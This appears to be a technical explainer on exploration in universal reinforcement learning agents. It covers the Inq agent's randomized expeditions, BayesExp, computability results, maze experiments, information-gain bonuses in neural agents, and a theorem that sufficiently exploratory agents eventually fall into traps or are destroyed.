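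Starting the bursts at random times would not be enough either. Once a burst begins, however unlikely it was, the agent is committed to a full horizon of exploration, and its value falls just as far. To be strongly optimal, an agent has to complete long exploratory runs infinitely often, yet late in its life it must never be likely to lose much of its remaining reward to one. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts BayesExp with Inq, a strongly optimal agent that decides at random at every step whether to explore.

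## Inq: exploring in proportion to expected learning

BayesExp misses strong optimality because each burst commits it to a full horizon of exploration. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but until 2019 nobody knew whether a randomized agent could. Cohen and colleagues then introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, and proved that its shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment, noisy or not. The only condition on the agent is that its effective horizon does not keep growing as it ages.

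Earlier agents with a guarantee this strong worked only for much smaller classes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes agents for finite classes, and for infinite classes that a finite number of environments can approximate. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment it can't yet rule out were the true one. In a finite deterministic class, each disappointment rules out at least one environment, so the disappointments must end, but in an infinite class they may never end. In the example of the safe and the risky action, however often the risky action has failed, there is still an environment in which it starts to give reward at the next step. An optimist would therefore choose it forever, and if it never gives reward, would receive 0 at every step instead of 1/2.

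### Expeditions

At each step, Inq takes either the action that maximizes expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI would, or a step of an expedition. An $m$-step expedition is a plan for $m$ steps that specifies what to do after every possible percept. For each $m$, Inq considers only the plan with the highest expected information gain, which is the plan KL-KSA would choose if its next planning date were $m$ steps away.

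Inq considers expeditions of every length at once, including ones that began in the past. At step $t$, the expedition $(m,k)$ is the $m$-step plan that was most informative at step $t-k$, where $k$ runs from 0, for an expedition that would start now, to $m-1$. For example, expedition $(3,2)$ is a three-step plan from two steps ago, with one step left to take. For each expedition, Inq looks up the action its plan prescribes now, given what has happened in the last $k$ steps.

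Write $V_m(h)$ for the expected information gain of the best $m$-step plan from the history $h$. The probability that Inq takes the next step of expedition $(m,k)$ is

$$\rho_{m,k}(h_{<t})=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V_m(h_{<t-k})\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The probability is proportional to what the agent expected to learn from the whole expedition when it began, up to a cap that depends on the length. With the probability left over, Inq takes the reward-seeking action.

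Inq does not recalculate this expected gain during the expedition, so each of the $m$ steps has the same probability $\rho$, and Inq draws all $m$ with probability $\rho^m$. It also doesn't check whether it took the earlier steps, so it may draw the last step of an expedition after skipping the others. The prescribed action is then arbitrary, because a plan's value does not depend on what it prescribes after actions it would never take. This wastes some steps but doesn't affect the proof.

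### The caps

The caps ensure that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. For each length $m$ there are $m$ expeditions to consider, one for each $k$, so their caps add up to

$$m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}=\frac{1}{m(m+1)}=\frac1m-\frac1{m+1}$$

Over all lengths the sum is $(1-\tfrac12)+(\tfrac12-\tfrac13)+(\tfrac13-\tfrac14)+\dots$, in which everything cancels except the initial 1.

| Length of expedition | Highest probability of each step | Highest total for all expeditions of this length | Highest probability of drawing every step |
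|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | about 1 in $2.6\times10^{30}$ |

The last column counts only draws of one particular expedition. Inq is more likely than this to carry out the plan, because other expeditions and the reward-seeking policy may prescribe the same actions.

When an expedition's expected gain is small, its probability is proportional to that gain, but the total probability of exploring falls much more slowly than the gain does. Suppose that $\eta$ is 1 and the agent has only one fact left to learn, which a single step would reveal. Every expedition then has the same expected gain, whatever its length. If that gain is 0.001 bits, the 45 expeditions of up to nine steps have a probability of 0.001 each, or 4.5 percent in total. All longer ones are at their caps, which add up to 10 percent,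 so Inq explores with a probability of 14.5 percent. If the gain were a millionth of a bit, the probability would still be about 1.5 percent.

### Why Inq draws again at every step

An agent that committed to whole expeditions would have the same problem as BayesExp. Its value could collapse at the start of every long expedition, even if such expeditions were rare and began at random.

Inq avoids this because it never has to continue an expedition it has started. After the first step of a 44-step expedition, the probability that Inq continues to the second step of that expedition is at most 1/87,120. If the total probability of exploring is small, Inq will almost certainly return to seeking reward immediately, so its value barely falls.

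The drawback is that Inq rarely finishes a long expedition. If it considered only new plans at each step, it might have no chance of finishing one, because each new plan could postpone the informative part, as happened to the agent that never opened the box. Keeping the old expeditions available gives Inq some chance of carrying out every plan exactly as first made.

### Why the probability depends on information

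Lattimore and Hutter's argument against deterministic agents uses an environment that starts to reward long runs of exploration only after the agent has made its last one. A random agent may never make a last long run. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. The probability goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit.

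A schedule based only on the agent's age can nevertheless fail when a discovery takes more than one step. Consider a door that the agent can open only at steps 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. Opening it takes two pushes in a row, each with a reward of 0, and a single push reveals nothing. In one world, the agent then receives a reward of 1 at every later step. In the other, it is back where it started, where the safe action gives 1/2. The agent assigns a probability of 2 percent to the first world. With $\gamma=0.9$, pushing twice is worth

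$$0.02\times0.81+0.98\times0.405\approx0.413$$

which is less than 0.5, so a reward seeker never pushes.

Now let an agent push at random with probability $1/\log_2 t$, which falls far more slowly than $1/t$. When the door can open at step $2^n$, the agent gets through with a probability just under $1/n^2$. The probability that it fails every time is therefore slightly more than

$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\tfrac12$$

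so the agent will more likely than not stay outside forever, even though it pushes infinitely often. If it is in the first world, it falls about 0.31 short of the best value at every opportunity and is not strongly optimal.

For Inq, getting through the door is worth 0.141 bits at every opportunity until it succeeds. With $\eta=1$, this is above the cap for two-step expeditions, so Inq's chance of getting through is at least 1/144 each time, at any age. Late in its life the chance is about 0.23, because longer expeditions and ones that began before the opportunity also prescribe the two pushes, and expeditions that begin after the first push prescribe the second. Given infinitely many opportunities, Inq therefore gets through with probability 1.

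In their later paper on the dangers of curiosity, Cohen and colleagues remark that simpler methods of exploring, such as sometimes acting at random, are asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments. Information-based methods are among the few known to work in general.

### How the proof limits exploration

The proof first shows that the probability of each expedition goes to zero. For a fixed length $m$, let $\rho_t$ be the probability at step $t$ of starting an $m$-step expedition with expected gain $V$. Inq carries out the whole expedition with probability at least $\rho_t^m$, so its expected gain over the next $m$ steps is at least $\rho_t^m V$ bits. Since $\rho_t$ is at most $\eta V$, this gain is at least $\rho_t^{m+1}/\eta$.

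Now divide the agent's life into consecutive blocks of $m$ steps. The expected gains of separate blocks add up, and their total can't exceed the entropy of the prior. There are $m$ ways to place the blocks, depending on where the first one starts, and together these cover every possible starting step. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big]\le m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

As with KL-KSA, the bound in the true environment is larger by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$ but still finite. So with probability 1 the sum is finite and $\rho_t$ goes to zero. An expedition that began earlier keeps the probability it had at its start, so its probability goes to zero too.

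The prior must have finite entropy, because the bound would otherwise be infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore give Inq a slightly steeper version of AIXI's prior.

Because of the caps, the total probability of exploring also goes to zero. Without them, the probability of each expedition could go to zero while new, longer ones took its place, since there are infinitely many expeditions. The caps limit the total probability of expeditions of $M$ steps or more to $1/M$. Suppose we want the total to stay below 2 percent. Expeditions of 100 steps or more contribute at most 1 percent. There are only $1+2+\dots+99=4{,}950$ shorter ones, and the probability of each goes to zero, so their sum eventually stays below 1 percent. The same argument works for any percentage.

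### From rare exploration to optimal value

Inq sets its probabilities so that it explores less only when it has learned enough, and does not stop too soon as AIXI does. For a fixed length $m$, the cap is a fixed positive number, so $\rho_t$ can go to zero only if the expected gain of the best $m$-step plan also goes to zero.

As with KL-KSA, the mixture's predictions then become correct for every $m$-step plan, including plans Inq never carries out, because the true environment's weight stays above some positive number.

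To see how correct predictions lead to optimal value, take $\gamma=0.9$ again and consider only the next 44 steps, which leaves out less than 1 percent of the discount weight. Eventually, Inq predicts those steps accurately enough to misjudge any policy's value over them by at most 0.01. Its reward-seeking policy then falls at most 0.04 short of the best one. Misjudging each of the two policies adds at most 0.01 to this gap, and so does leaving out each policy's later rewards.

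Inq must also actually follow its reward-seeking policy. If the total probability of exploring stays below 0.001, Inq follows it for all 44 steps with a probability of at least

$$0.999^{44}\approx0.957$$

so exploration costs at most another 0.043, and the whole shortfall is less than 0.09. With a longer window and smaller errors, the same calculation brings the shortfall below any positive number.

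This last step is where the theorem needs the bounded horizon. For every $\varepsilon$ there must be a single number of steps $m$ such that

$$\frac{\Gamma_{t+m}}{\Gamma_t}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{at every age } t$$

Under geometric discounting with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 steps are enough for $\varepsilon=0.01$ at any age. If the number of steps needed kept growing with age, the earlier parts of the proof would not help, because they establish correct predictions only for plans of a fixed length.

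Inq also depends on randomness. A deterministic agent either takes a given exploratory action or doesn't, whereas Inq can explore with arbitrarily small probability at every step and still eventually complete any expedition that continues to offer a fixed amount of information.

### How slowly Inq may learn

The theorem gives no rate of learning. The inequality for $\rho_t$ does limit how long Inq can go on exploring, but the limits are far too large to be useful. With a prior entropy of 20 bits and $\eta=1$, the expected number of steps at which a one-step expedition has a probability of 0.1 or more is at most $20/0.1^2=2{,}000$. The corresponding limit on the number of steps at which a ten-step expedition is at its cap is

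$$10\times20\times1{,}100^{11}\approx5.7\times10^{35}$$

and in the true environment both limits are larger by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$.

Inq can be slow in practice as well as in the bounds. Suppose the door took ten pushes instead of two. Counting all the expeditions that prescribe each push, including those that begin partway through, the probability that Inq would get through is about $1.3\times10^{-9}$ at each opportunity, or one in about 770 million. An agent that flipped a fair coin to decide whether to push would get through one time in 1,024. Planning helps Inq choose what to explore, but drawing again at every step makes it very unlikely to persist. BayesExp would push ten times in a row once its threshold fell below 0.141 bits and its horizon reached ten steps.

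Cohen and colleagues hoped to bound Inq's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, in Markov decision processes where the agent can recover from every mistake. A later paper, *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), suggests that rewarding information can lead to high regret. It studies agents that add a weighted bonus for expected information gain to their value estimates. After $n$ observations, the error in a value estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but the expected information from one more observation shrinks like $1/n$. For a slot machine that has paid on half of 10,000 pulls, the typical error in the estimated odds is 0.005, while another pull is expected to yield only about 0.00007 bits. With a fixed weight, the bonus soon becomes too small to correct an underestimate, so these agents may stop choosing the best action. Their regret then grows in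 proportion to the number of episodes.

The result shows that an agent can seek information in a principled way and still lose a lot of reward. It doesn't apply directly to Inq, which uses information to set the probability of an action instead of adding it to the action's value. Inq could therefore still return to an option it underrates.

### What the theorem does not promise

No computable agent can match Inq's guarantee for the full class. Lattimore and Hutter showed this for deterministic agents by constructing an environment that computes the agent's next action and rewards only a different one. Cohen and colleagues point out that a small change extends the argument to randomized agents. If there are two actions, the environment can compute the agent's probabilities until it finds an action with a probability below 0.51, then give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other. The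 agent's value then never exceeds 0.51, although a value of 1 is achievable. For a finite class of computable environments, however, Inq is computable.

The guarantee also does not protect against an early disaster, because strong optimality compares the agent only with what is still achievable after its mistakes. Inq does not seek out traps, but it ignores reward when exploring, and its one-step expeditions also ignore anything the agent could learn or do afterwards. If pulling an unfamiliar lever is the most informative single action and is worth at least half a bit, then with $\eta=1$ Inq pulls it with probability at least 1/2, even if it assigns a substantial probability to the lever destroying it. Longer expeditions may leave the lever until last, since destruction would prevent further learning, but their probabilities have lower caps.

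The value of $\eta$ affects how readily Inq explores for small amounts of information. The theorem holds for every positive $\eta$, so it doesn't help in choosing a value.

### Agents that become more farsighted

The bounded-horizon assumption excludes agents that look further ahead as they age. Under the discount function $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, 99 percent of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies within the next $99t$ steps, which is 99,000 steps at step 1,000 and 99 million at step one million. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal with such a discount function, because its horizon may grow faster than it can learn about the more distant future. They also "tenuously" suspect that no agent whose horizon keeps growing can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

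The evidence for this wider suspicion is incomplete. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem for the same discount function rules out weak optimality only for deterministic agents, not random ones. Some discount functions also fall between the two extremes, such as $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose horizon grows only about as fast as $\sqrt t$. BayesExp can be weakly optimal with this function, but Inq's theorem does not apply.

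Even with this slower growth, drawing again at every step is a serious obstacle for Inq. At step 10,000, 99 percent of the remaining weight lies within about 940 steps. An agent that explored with probability 1/2 at every step would explore for 940 steps in a row with a probability of about $10^{-283}$. As the agent ages, the probability of a full-length run falls so fast that its sum over all future steps is finite, and such runs eventually stop. Full-length runs are even rarer for Inq, because its total probability of exploring goes to zero. An agent might avoid this by drawing less often as its horizon grows, for example once per hundredth of the horizon, so that a full expedition always takes the same number of draws. Each decision to explore would then commit it for only a small part of its horizon. Inq's proof does not establish whether such an agent's predictions would become accurate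 over the whole growing horizon.

Catt posed the same open problem in 2022, asking whether Inq is strongly optimal for more farsighted agents, whether a modified version could be, or whether the goal is impossible.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that doesn't model its environment. It directly predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance $\varepsilon$ the designer chooses in advance. The proof assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour, which is a demanding condition because that behaviour depends on the predictions.

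Under their theorem, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.05, AIQI acts at random on at most one step in 2,000. Because this rate never falls, AIQI keeps losing a little reward forever, whereas Inq's shortfall goes to zero. AIQI's guarantee also covers only geometric discounting and discount functions that fall faster, so it doesn't resolve the question of growing horizons. Kim and Lee propose studying AIQI with more sophisticated exploration than a fixed rate, such as that of knowledge-seeking agents.

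## Computability and experiments

No program can run these agents exactly when their class contains all computable environments, so a program can at best approximate them. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model is useless if an ordinary computer can't approximate it, and set limit computability as the minimum requirement.

### Answers that settle eventually

A function is limit computable if some program produces provisional answers that converge to the right one. An example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. No program can always finish with the correct answer. But a program can run the given program, answer "no" while it runs, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, though someone who reads "no" after a billion steps still can't tell whether it is final.

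A computer can approximate the mixture's predictions in a similar way. It runs the programs for all possible worlds side by side and keeps a running total of the weight of those that reproduce the history. Suppose that after an hour it has found such programs with a total weight of 0.010, and that those predicting a light at the next step have a weight of 0.008. Its estimate of the probability of a light is then 0.8. If it later finds more such programs with a weight of 0.006, of which 0.001 belongs to programs that predict the light, the estimate drops to $0.009/0.016$, or about 0.56. The estimate can rise or fall as the computer finds more programs, but it converges to the mixture's prediction.

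For a knowledge-seeking agent with a finite horizon, the value of the best plan is limit computable too. Determining which plan is best is harder. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. A program that always outputs the action with the higher current estimate would then never settle on one action.

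The difficulty disappears if the program only has to come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best value. It can keep its current action until another action's estimate is higher by more than $\varepsilon$. Once the estimates are close to their final values, every further switch raises the true value by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so with finitely many actions the switching eventually stops.

Leike and Hutter proved that the Shannon agent and KL-KSA both have limit-computable policies within any $\varepsilon$ of the best, meaning that a program can converge to such a policy. Their bound for exactly optimal policies is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks incomputable functions by how much help a computer would need to compute them. A program could converge to these policies if it could consult an oracle, an imagined device that solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter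 expect that the oracle is necessary, but they did not prove it.

Similarly, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by the same two researchers, proves that AIXI is not limit computable, but that a version within $\varepsilon$ of the best value is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon.

These results also favour normalizing the mixture, as the agents above do, to handle the probability that goes missing because some programs stop producing output. Leike and Hutter proved that a seemingly cleaner alternative, removing every program that ever stops producing output, gives a mixture that is not limit computable for some choices of universal computer. Watching a program's output for a finite time cannot prove whether the output will continue forever.

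The original BayesExp follows exactly optimal policies, so Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. They modified it to follow near-optimal policies and proved that, if a suitable computable sequence of thresholds exists, the modified version is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. The small errors in its policies shrink over time, so they don't prevent weak asymptotic optimality.

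However, a robot could not simply run this version, because it has to act at some point and the theorem does not limit how long the program takes to reach its final choice of even the first action.

### Worlds small enough to compute

With a finite class of environments, the mixture is an ordinary sum, and only planning still takes too much computation to do exactly. Orseau et al. tested KL-KSA on toy problems in 2013 and report that it behaved as expected. Aslanides et al. later used the AIXIjs software to compare the main agents in a shared test environment.

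The world is a square grid of tiles, laid out as a maze. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stands still, and it observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only by receiving points there.

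A 6×6 grid with only two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 69 billion, which is too many to list. The experiments therefore use two simpler kinds of belief.

- **Known map.** The agent knows the walls and the payment probability, but not where the dispenser is. A 10×10 grid gives 100 possible worlds, which start with equal weights. A single payment identifies the true world. Without a payment, each step on a tile divides the odds that the dispenser is there by four, so four steps divide them by 256.
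- **Independent cells.** The agent also has to learn the map, and it keeps a separate belief about each tile. It recognizes a wall as soon as it stands next to one. After $n$ visits to an open tile without a payment, it gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the tile is empty. This is 2/3 after one visit and 11/12 after ten. Finding a dispenser on one tile tells the agent nothing about the others.

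The independent cells need far less memory than a list of all grids, but they make information gain harder to calculate, because one percept may depend on several tiles and beliefs about neighbouring tiles can become linked. *AIXIjs* therefore replaces the entropy of the full beliefs with a quantity that is easier to compute. It rescales the probabilities of a dispenser on each tile to add up to 1, then computes the entropy of the result. With this class, KL-KSA maximizes the expected fall in this substitute entropy.

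### Planning by simulation

An exact planner would consider every action and every possible percept at each step up to the horizon. The experiments instead use ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The planner draws a world from the agent's current beliefs, simulates a few steps in it, and records the utility the agent would have collected. During the simulation, it updates the agent's beliefs as if the percepts were real. A knowledge seeker needs these updates because the value of a second test depends on the result of the first. The planner then restores the original beliefs and simulates again.

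To decide which action $a$ to simulate after a history $h$, ρUCT picks the one with the highest score:

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the average utility so far, $m$ is the horizon, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest utilities possible in one step, and $T$ is the number of earlier simulations. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the planner has rarely tried. With $C=1$ and 600 simulations, the second term is 0.80 for an action tried 10 times and 0.25 for one tried 100 times.

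In the main experiments, the planner ran 600 simulations per step and looked six steps ahead. With five actions, there are 15,625 sequences of that length, so it could try at most 4 percent of them. It also had no built-in information about the structure of a maze, and many of its simulations moved back and forth between the same tiles.

Even this takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the reward seeker's planning time is proportional to the product of the number of simulations, the horizon, the number of worlds and the number of actions. For the known map on a 10×10 grid, that product is 1.8 million per step. KL-KSA also computes the entropy of its beliefs at every simulated step, which multiplies the worst-case time by 100.

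### How much of the maze the agents explore

*AIXIjs* measured exploration as the share of reachable tiles an agent had visited after 200 steps. Each result is an average over 50 runs in the same 10×10 maze, with one standard deviation.

| Agent | Known map | Independent cells |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square agent | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon agent | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

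KL-KSA explored most with both kinds of belief, but the result for the known map is weak evidence that it is better at deliberate exploration. Once an agent with a known map receives a reward, it knows everything about the world except the outcomes of the dispenser's random rewards. All actions are then worth 0 bits to KL-KSA, and since the software breaks ties at random, the agent wanders and finds some new tiles by chance. The entropy-seeking agents stay on the dispenser, whose rewards have an entropy of 0.81 bits at every step. At least part of the 11-point gap therefore comes from KL-KSA's random walk. The gap is also only a little more than twice its standard error.

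The independent cells give a fairer test because finding the dispenser leaves most of the agent's uncertainty unresolved. KL-KSA visited over 90 percent of the maze in the first 100 steps, with very little variation between runs.

When the map is known, the agents differ little until they find the dispenser. While 50 tiles are still equally likely to hold it, stepping onto one of them is worth 0.112 bits to the Shannon agent and 0.096 bits to KL-KSA, so both have a reason to search.

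Another experiment put a noisy tile next to the starting point. The tile showed random percepts from an alphabet so large that each percept was less probable than anything the agent could expect elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stayed on that tile and did not explore, while KL-KSA explored the maze normally. *AIXIjs* describes this world as built to defeat the two entropy seekers, so the result confirms that the fault is real but does not measure how often it would matter. The ordinary maze is better evidence of that, since its only random tile was the dispenser and the entropy seekers got stuck there too.

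*AIXIjs* explains the Shannon agent's poor result with independent cells differently. The agent's utility has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess $\beta$. If the guess is too low, the agent seeks out very improbable percepts. If it is too high, the first term of the score becomes tiny and the planner mostly spreads its simulations evenly. The Square agent does not have this problem and explored 14 percentage points more of the maze.

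### What the reward seekers did

The choice of beliefs also affected the reward-seeking Bayesian agent. With a known map, it stays at the dispenser once it has found it. With independent cells, it sometimes found the dispenser and then left, because it still thought that other tiles might hold one. According to both accounts of the experiments, it explored more with independent cells. Aslanides and colleagues write that it also performed significantly better, whereas *AIXIjs* reports that its average reward was considerably lower.

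More oddly, the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward than the reward seeker when all three were given the map. The two entropy seekers don't aim for reward, but here the only random tile was also the one that gave it. *AIXIjs* could not explain why the reward seeker did so much worse. The reward seeker still collected less when its planner had 2,000 simulations per step, and a programming error seemed unlikely because the agents differ by a single line of code.

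The result is consistent with the theory, because a Bayes-optimal agent does best on average over all the worlds in its prior, and these runs took place in only one of them. A six-step planner with a few hundred simulations is also not Bayes-optimal. The result also shows that the planner can affect scores as much as the agent's goal does.

A separate experiment isolated the planner's influence by using an agent that already knew its environment. The agent could take a small reward of 4 at each step, or give it up and receive 1,000 once every six steps. It had to plan six steps ahead to find the better policy, but success also depended on $C$. The agent performed optimally with $C$ between 0.05 and 0.5. It missed the large reward with $C=0.01$ and found it unreliably with $C=1$, the default in the maze experiments.

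### Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq with two weakly optimal agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a full horizon as if that environment were the true one, then draws again.

The tests used mazes of 10×10 and 20×20 tiles, each with one dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. Cohen and colleagues averaged each agent's reward over 50 runs, with 600 simulations per decision, a planning horizon of six steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=1$. The commands on the accompanying demo page, *Roger the robot :)*, set each run to 200 steps.

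Inq performed about as well as BayesExp on both grids. It matched Thompson sampling on the small grid and beat it on the large one. Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling did worse there because it often draws a world whose dispenser is more than six steps away. The planner then finds no reward within six steps, so the agent moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles.

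If this explanation is right, the difference comes partly from the short horizon. Aslanides and colleagues had found a similar weakness on the 10×10 grid, where Thompson sampling earned less than the ordinary Bayesian agent. Planning for one world takes less computation than planning for a mixture, so they also gave both agents the same computing time (100 milliseconds per action) and a horizon of ten steps, and the gap narrowed.

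With $\gamma=0.99$, the planner's six steps contain only 5.9 percent of the discount weight, and it takes 459 steps to cover 99 percent. BayesExp's bursts are supposed to last for the effective horizon, but here they lasted six steps.

The tests also hardly used Inq's longer expeditions. The longest had six steps, and the probability of drawing all six is at most about 1 in $2.6\times10^{14}$. The 50 runs on each grid totaled only 10,000 steps. Inq could still explore for several steps in a row when different expeditions called for the same moves, as they would near a group of unexplored tiles.

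An agent in the maze can walk back from any tile, and each new tile yields some information at once. Cohen and colleagues note that good exploration in such a world just means visiting new places. *AIXIjs* reports that a horizon of two steps was often enough, because the agent could head for the nearest promising tile. The maze has nothing like the long corridor or the door that opens only after ten pushes, where BayesExp and Inq should behave differently.

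The results therefore suggest only that exploring for information works at least as well as Thompson sampling when the model class is small and the agent plans just a few steps ahead. Runs of 200 steps can't test the difference between weak and strong optimality.

### From lists of worlds to neural networks

The programmer can list the possible worlds for an agent in a maze, but no useful list exists for a robot that learns from camera images. The robot's model of the world is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its beliefs would then be a probability distribution over all those weights, and applying Bayes' rule exactly would take far too much computation.

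VIME, which Houthooft, Chen, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, was an early answer. It uses a variational approximation, replacing the exact posterior over the network's weights with the closest distribution from a simpler family, in which each weight has its own mean and variance. After a new observation, it computes the KL divergence of the updated distribution from the old one and adds this to the reward. This keeps the basic idea of KL-KSA but loses the dependencies between weights. If the data show only that two weights add up to 1, the exact posterior captures this, but VIME's approximation treats the two weights as independent. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* points out that knowledge seeking and several related motivations can benefit from variational methods.

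Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, use an ensemble instead. They train several networks to predict the next state and reward, and take the disagreement between them as a measure of what the agent does not know. If $\sigma_j(s,a)$ is the disagreement about the $j$-th predicted number in state $s$ after action $a$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the bonus for information is

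$$I_u(s,a)=\sum_j\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is an upper bound on the expected information gain. With logarithms in base 2, a single predicted number adds 1 bit to the bonus if the networks disagree by as much as the noise, and 0.014 bits if they disagree by a tenth as much. If the networks agree, the bonus is zero, however noisy the outcome is.

The simplest version of the method resembles Inq. At each step, the agent takes the most informative action with a small probability and the most rewarding action otherwise. But the designer sets that probability in advance, whereas Inq derives it from how much is left to learn. The main version gives every action a probability proportional to

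$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}+I(s,a)\right)$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated long-term value, $I$ is its expected information gain and $\alpha$ controls how much the agent explores. If two actions have equal value and one is expected to yield 1 natural unit more information, the agent chooses that one 73 percent of the time. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues replace $I$ with the upper bound and adjust its weight automatically during training.

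They added the method to several existing algorithms and tested these on simulated control tasks, including making a humanoid figure stand, walk and run from camera images. Averaged over five training runs per task, it performed best of the methods they compared. These results are much stronger evidence of practical use than the maze experiments. But the tests measured reward, so they don't show whether the agents learned to predict the results of actions they avoided, which the theorem guarantees for KL-KSA.

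The ensemble also has weaknesses that an exact posterior would not have. Networks with the same design and training data may all make the same mistake, in which case they don't disagree and the agent has no reason to investigate. The formula also assumes the same noise everywhere. Suppose the networks' disagreement and the assumed noise both have a variance of 1, but the real noise at a flickering screen has a variance of 100. The formula then gives the screen a bonus of 1 bit, instead of the 0.014 bits it would give with the correct noise level. This bonus shrinks only as the networks come to agree on the average picture.

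Perhaps the largest loss is in planning. A place becomes less informative once the agent has visited it, so the bonus should fall during a plan. Sukhija and colleagues leave this out and treat the bonus like an ordinary reward, a common simplification that they say works very well in practice. However, it can overstate how much the agent will learn. In the earlier example with flips and tests, KL-KSA values three tests at 0.862 bits in total. An agent that ignores its own future learning would count the first test's 0.531 bits three times, for a total of 1.593 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn.

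The same simplification can also make an agent overlook information completely. In the enciphered-message example, an agent whose bonuses depend only on its present beliefs would have no reason to read either the key or the copy.

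## Traps: how exploration can destroy or disable an agent

In the maze experiments, an agent could walk back from any tile, so a bad move did little more than waste time. In many other worlds, a bad move can do permanent harm. Cohen and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently dangerous world, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

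### The theorem

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the agent's shortfall to go to zero in every computable environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent's value does not approach 1 in its actual environment, which would require near-maximal reward over most of its effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either brings the event about or eventually becomes unable to.

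The theorem is interesting because one event it covers is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, and the theorem holds whichever definition is used. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. An agent that had arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine might count as destroyed under one definition but not another.

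"Can" also needs an exact meaning. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that keeps recurring forever and that a program could recognize from the history,
- a computable plan,
- a fixed number of steps $k$, and
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ above zero,

such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation always causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. A robot that passes the edge of a quarry every day meets these conditions if driving over the edge would wreck it at least half the time. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues then call the agent incapacitated.

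The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it requires the situation to recur regularly, meaning that its share of all steps does not fall toward zero. A robot that reaches the edge every hundredth step meets this condition, but one that reaches it only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not. In the second case, a weakly optimal agent could turn back every time, because weak optimality allows mistakes whose share of all steps falls toward zero.

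Theorists already knew that agents with low regret in worlds without traps tend to fall into traps in worlds that have them. The theorem shows that even asymptotic optimality, which only requires an agent to do as well as its past actions still allow, is dangerous.

### Why the agent tries everything

Both versions of the theorem rest on Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. For any computable plan, any number of steps $m$ and any recognizable situation that recurs forever, the probability is 1 that a strongly optimal agent follows the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

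To see why, start with a one-step plan, such as pulling a lever, and suppose that the agent pulls it exactly $n$ times. Consider a copy of the true world that behaves identently until pull number $n+1$ and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The copy is computable, because a program can simulate the true world and count the pulls. Since the agent never makes pull $n+1$, it cannot tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same way in both. In the copy, pulling the lever would be worth 1 each time the agent stands in front of it, but under No Heaven the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. Its shortfall in the copy therefore does not go to zero, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

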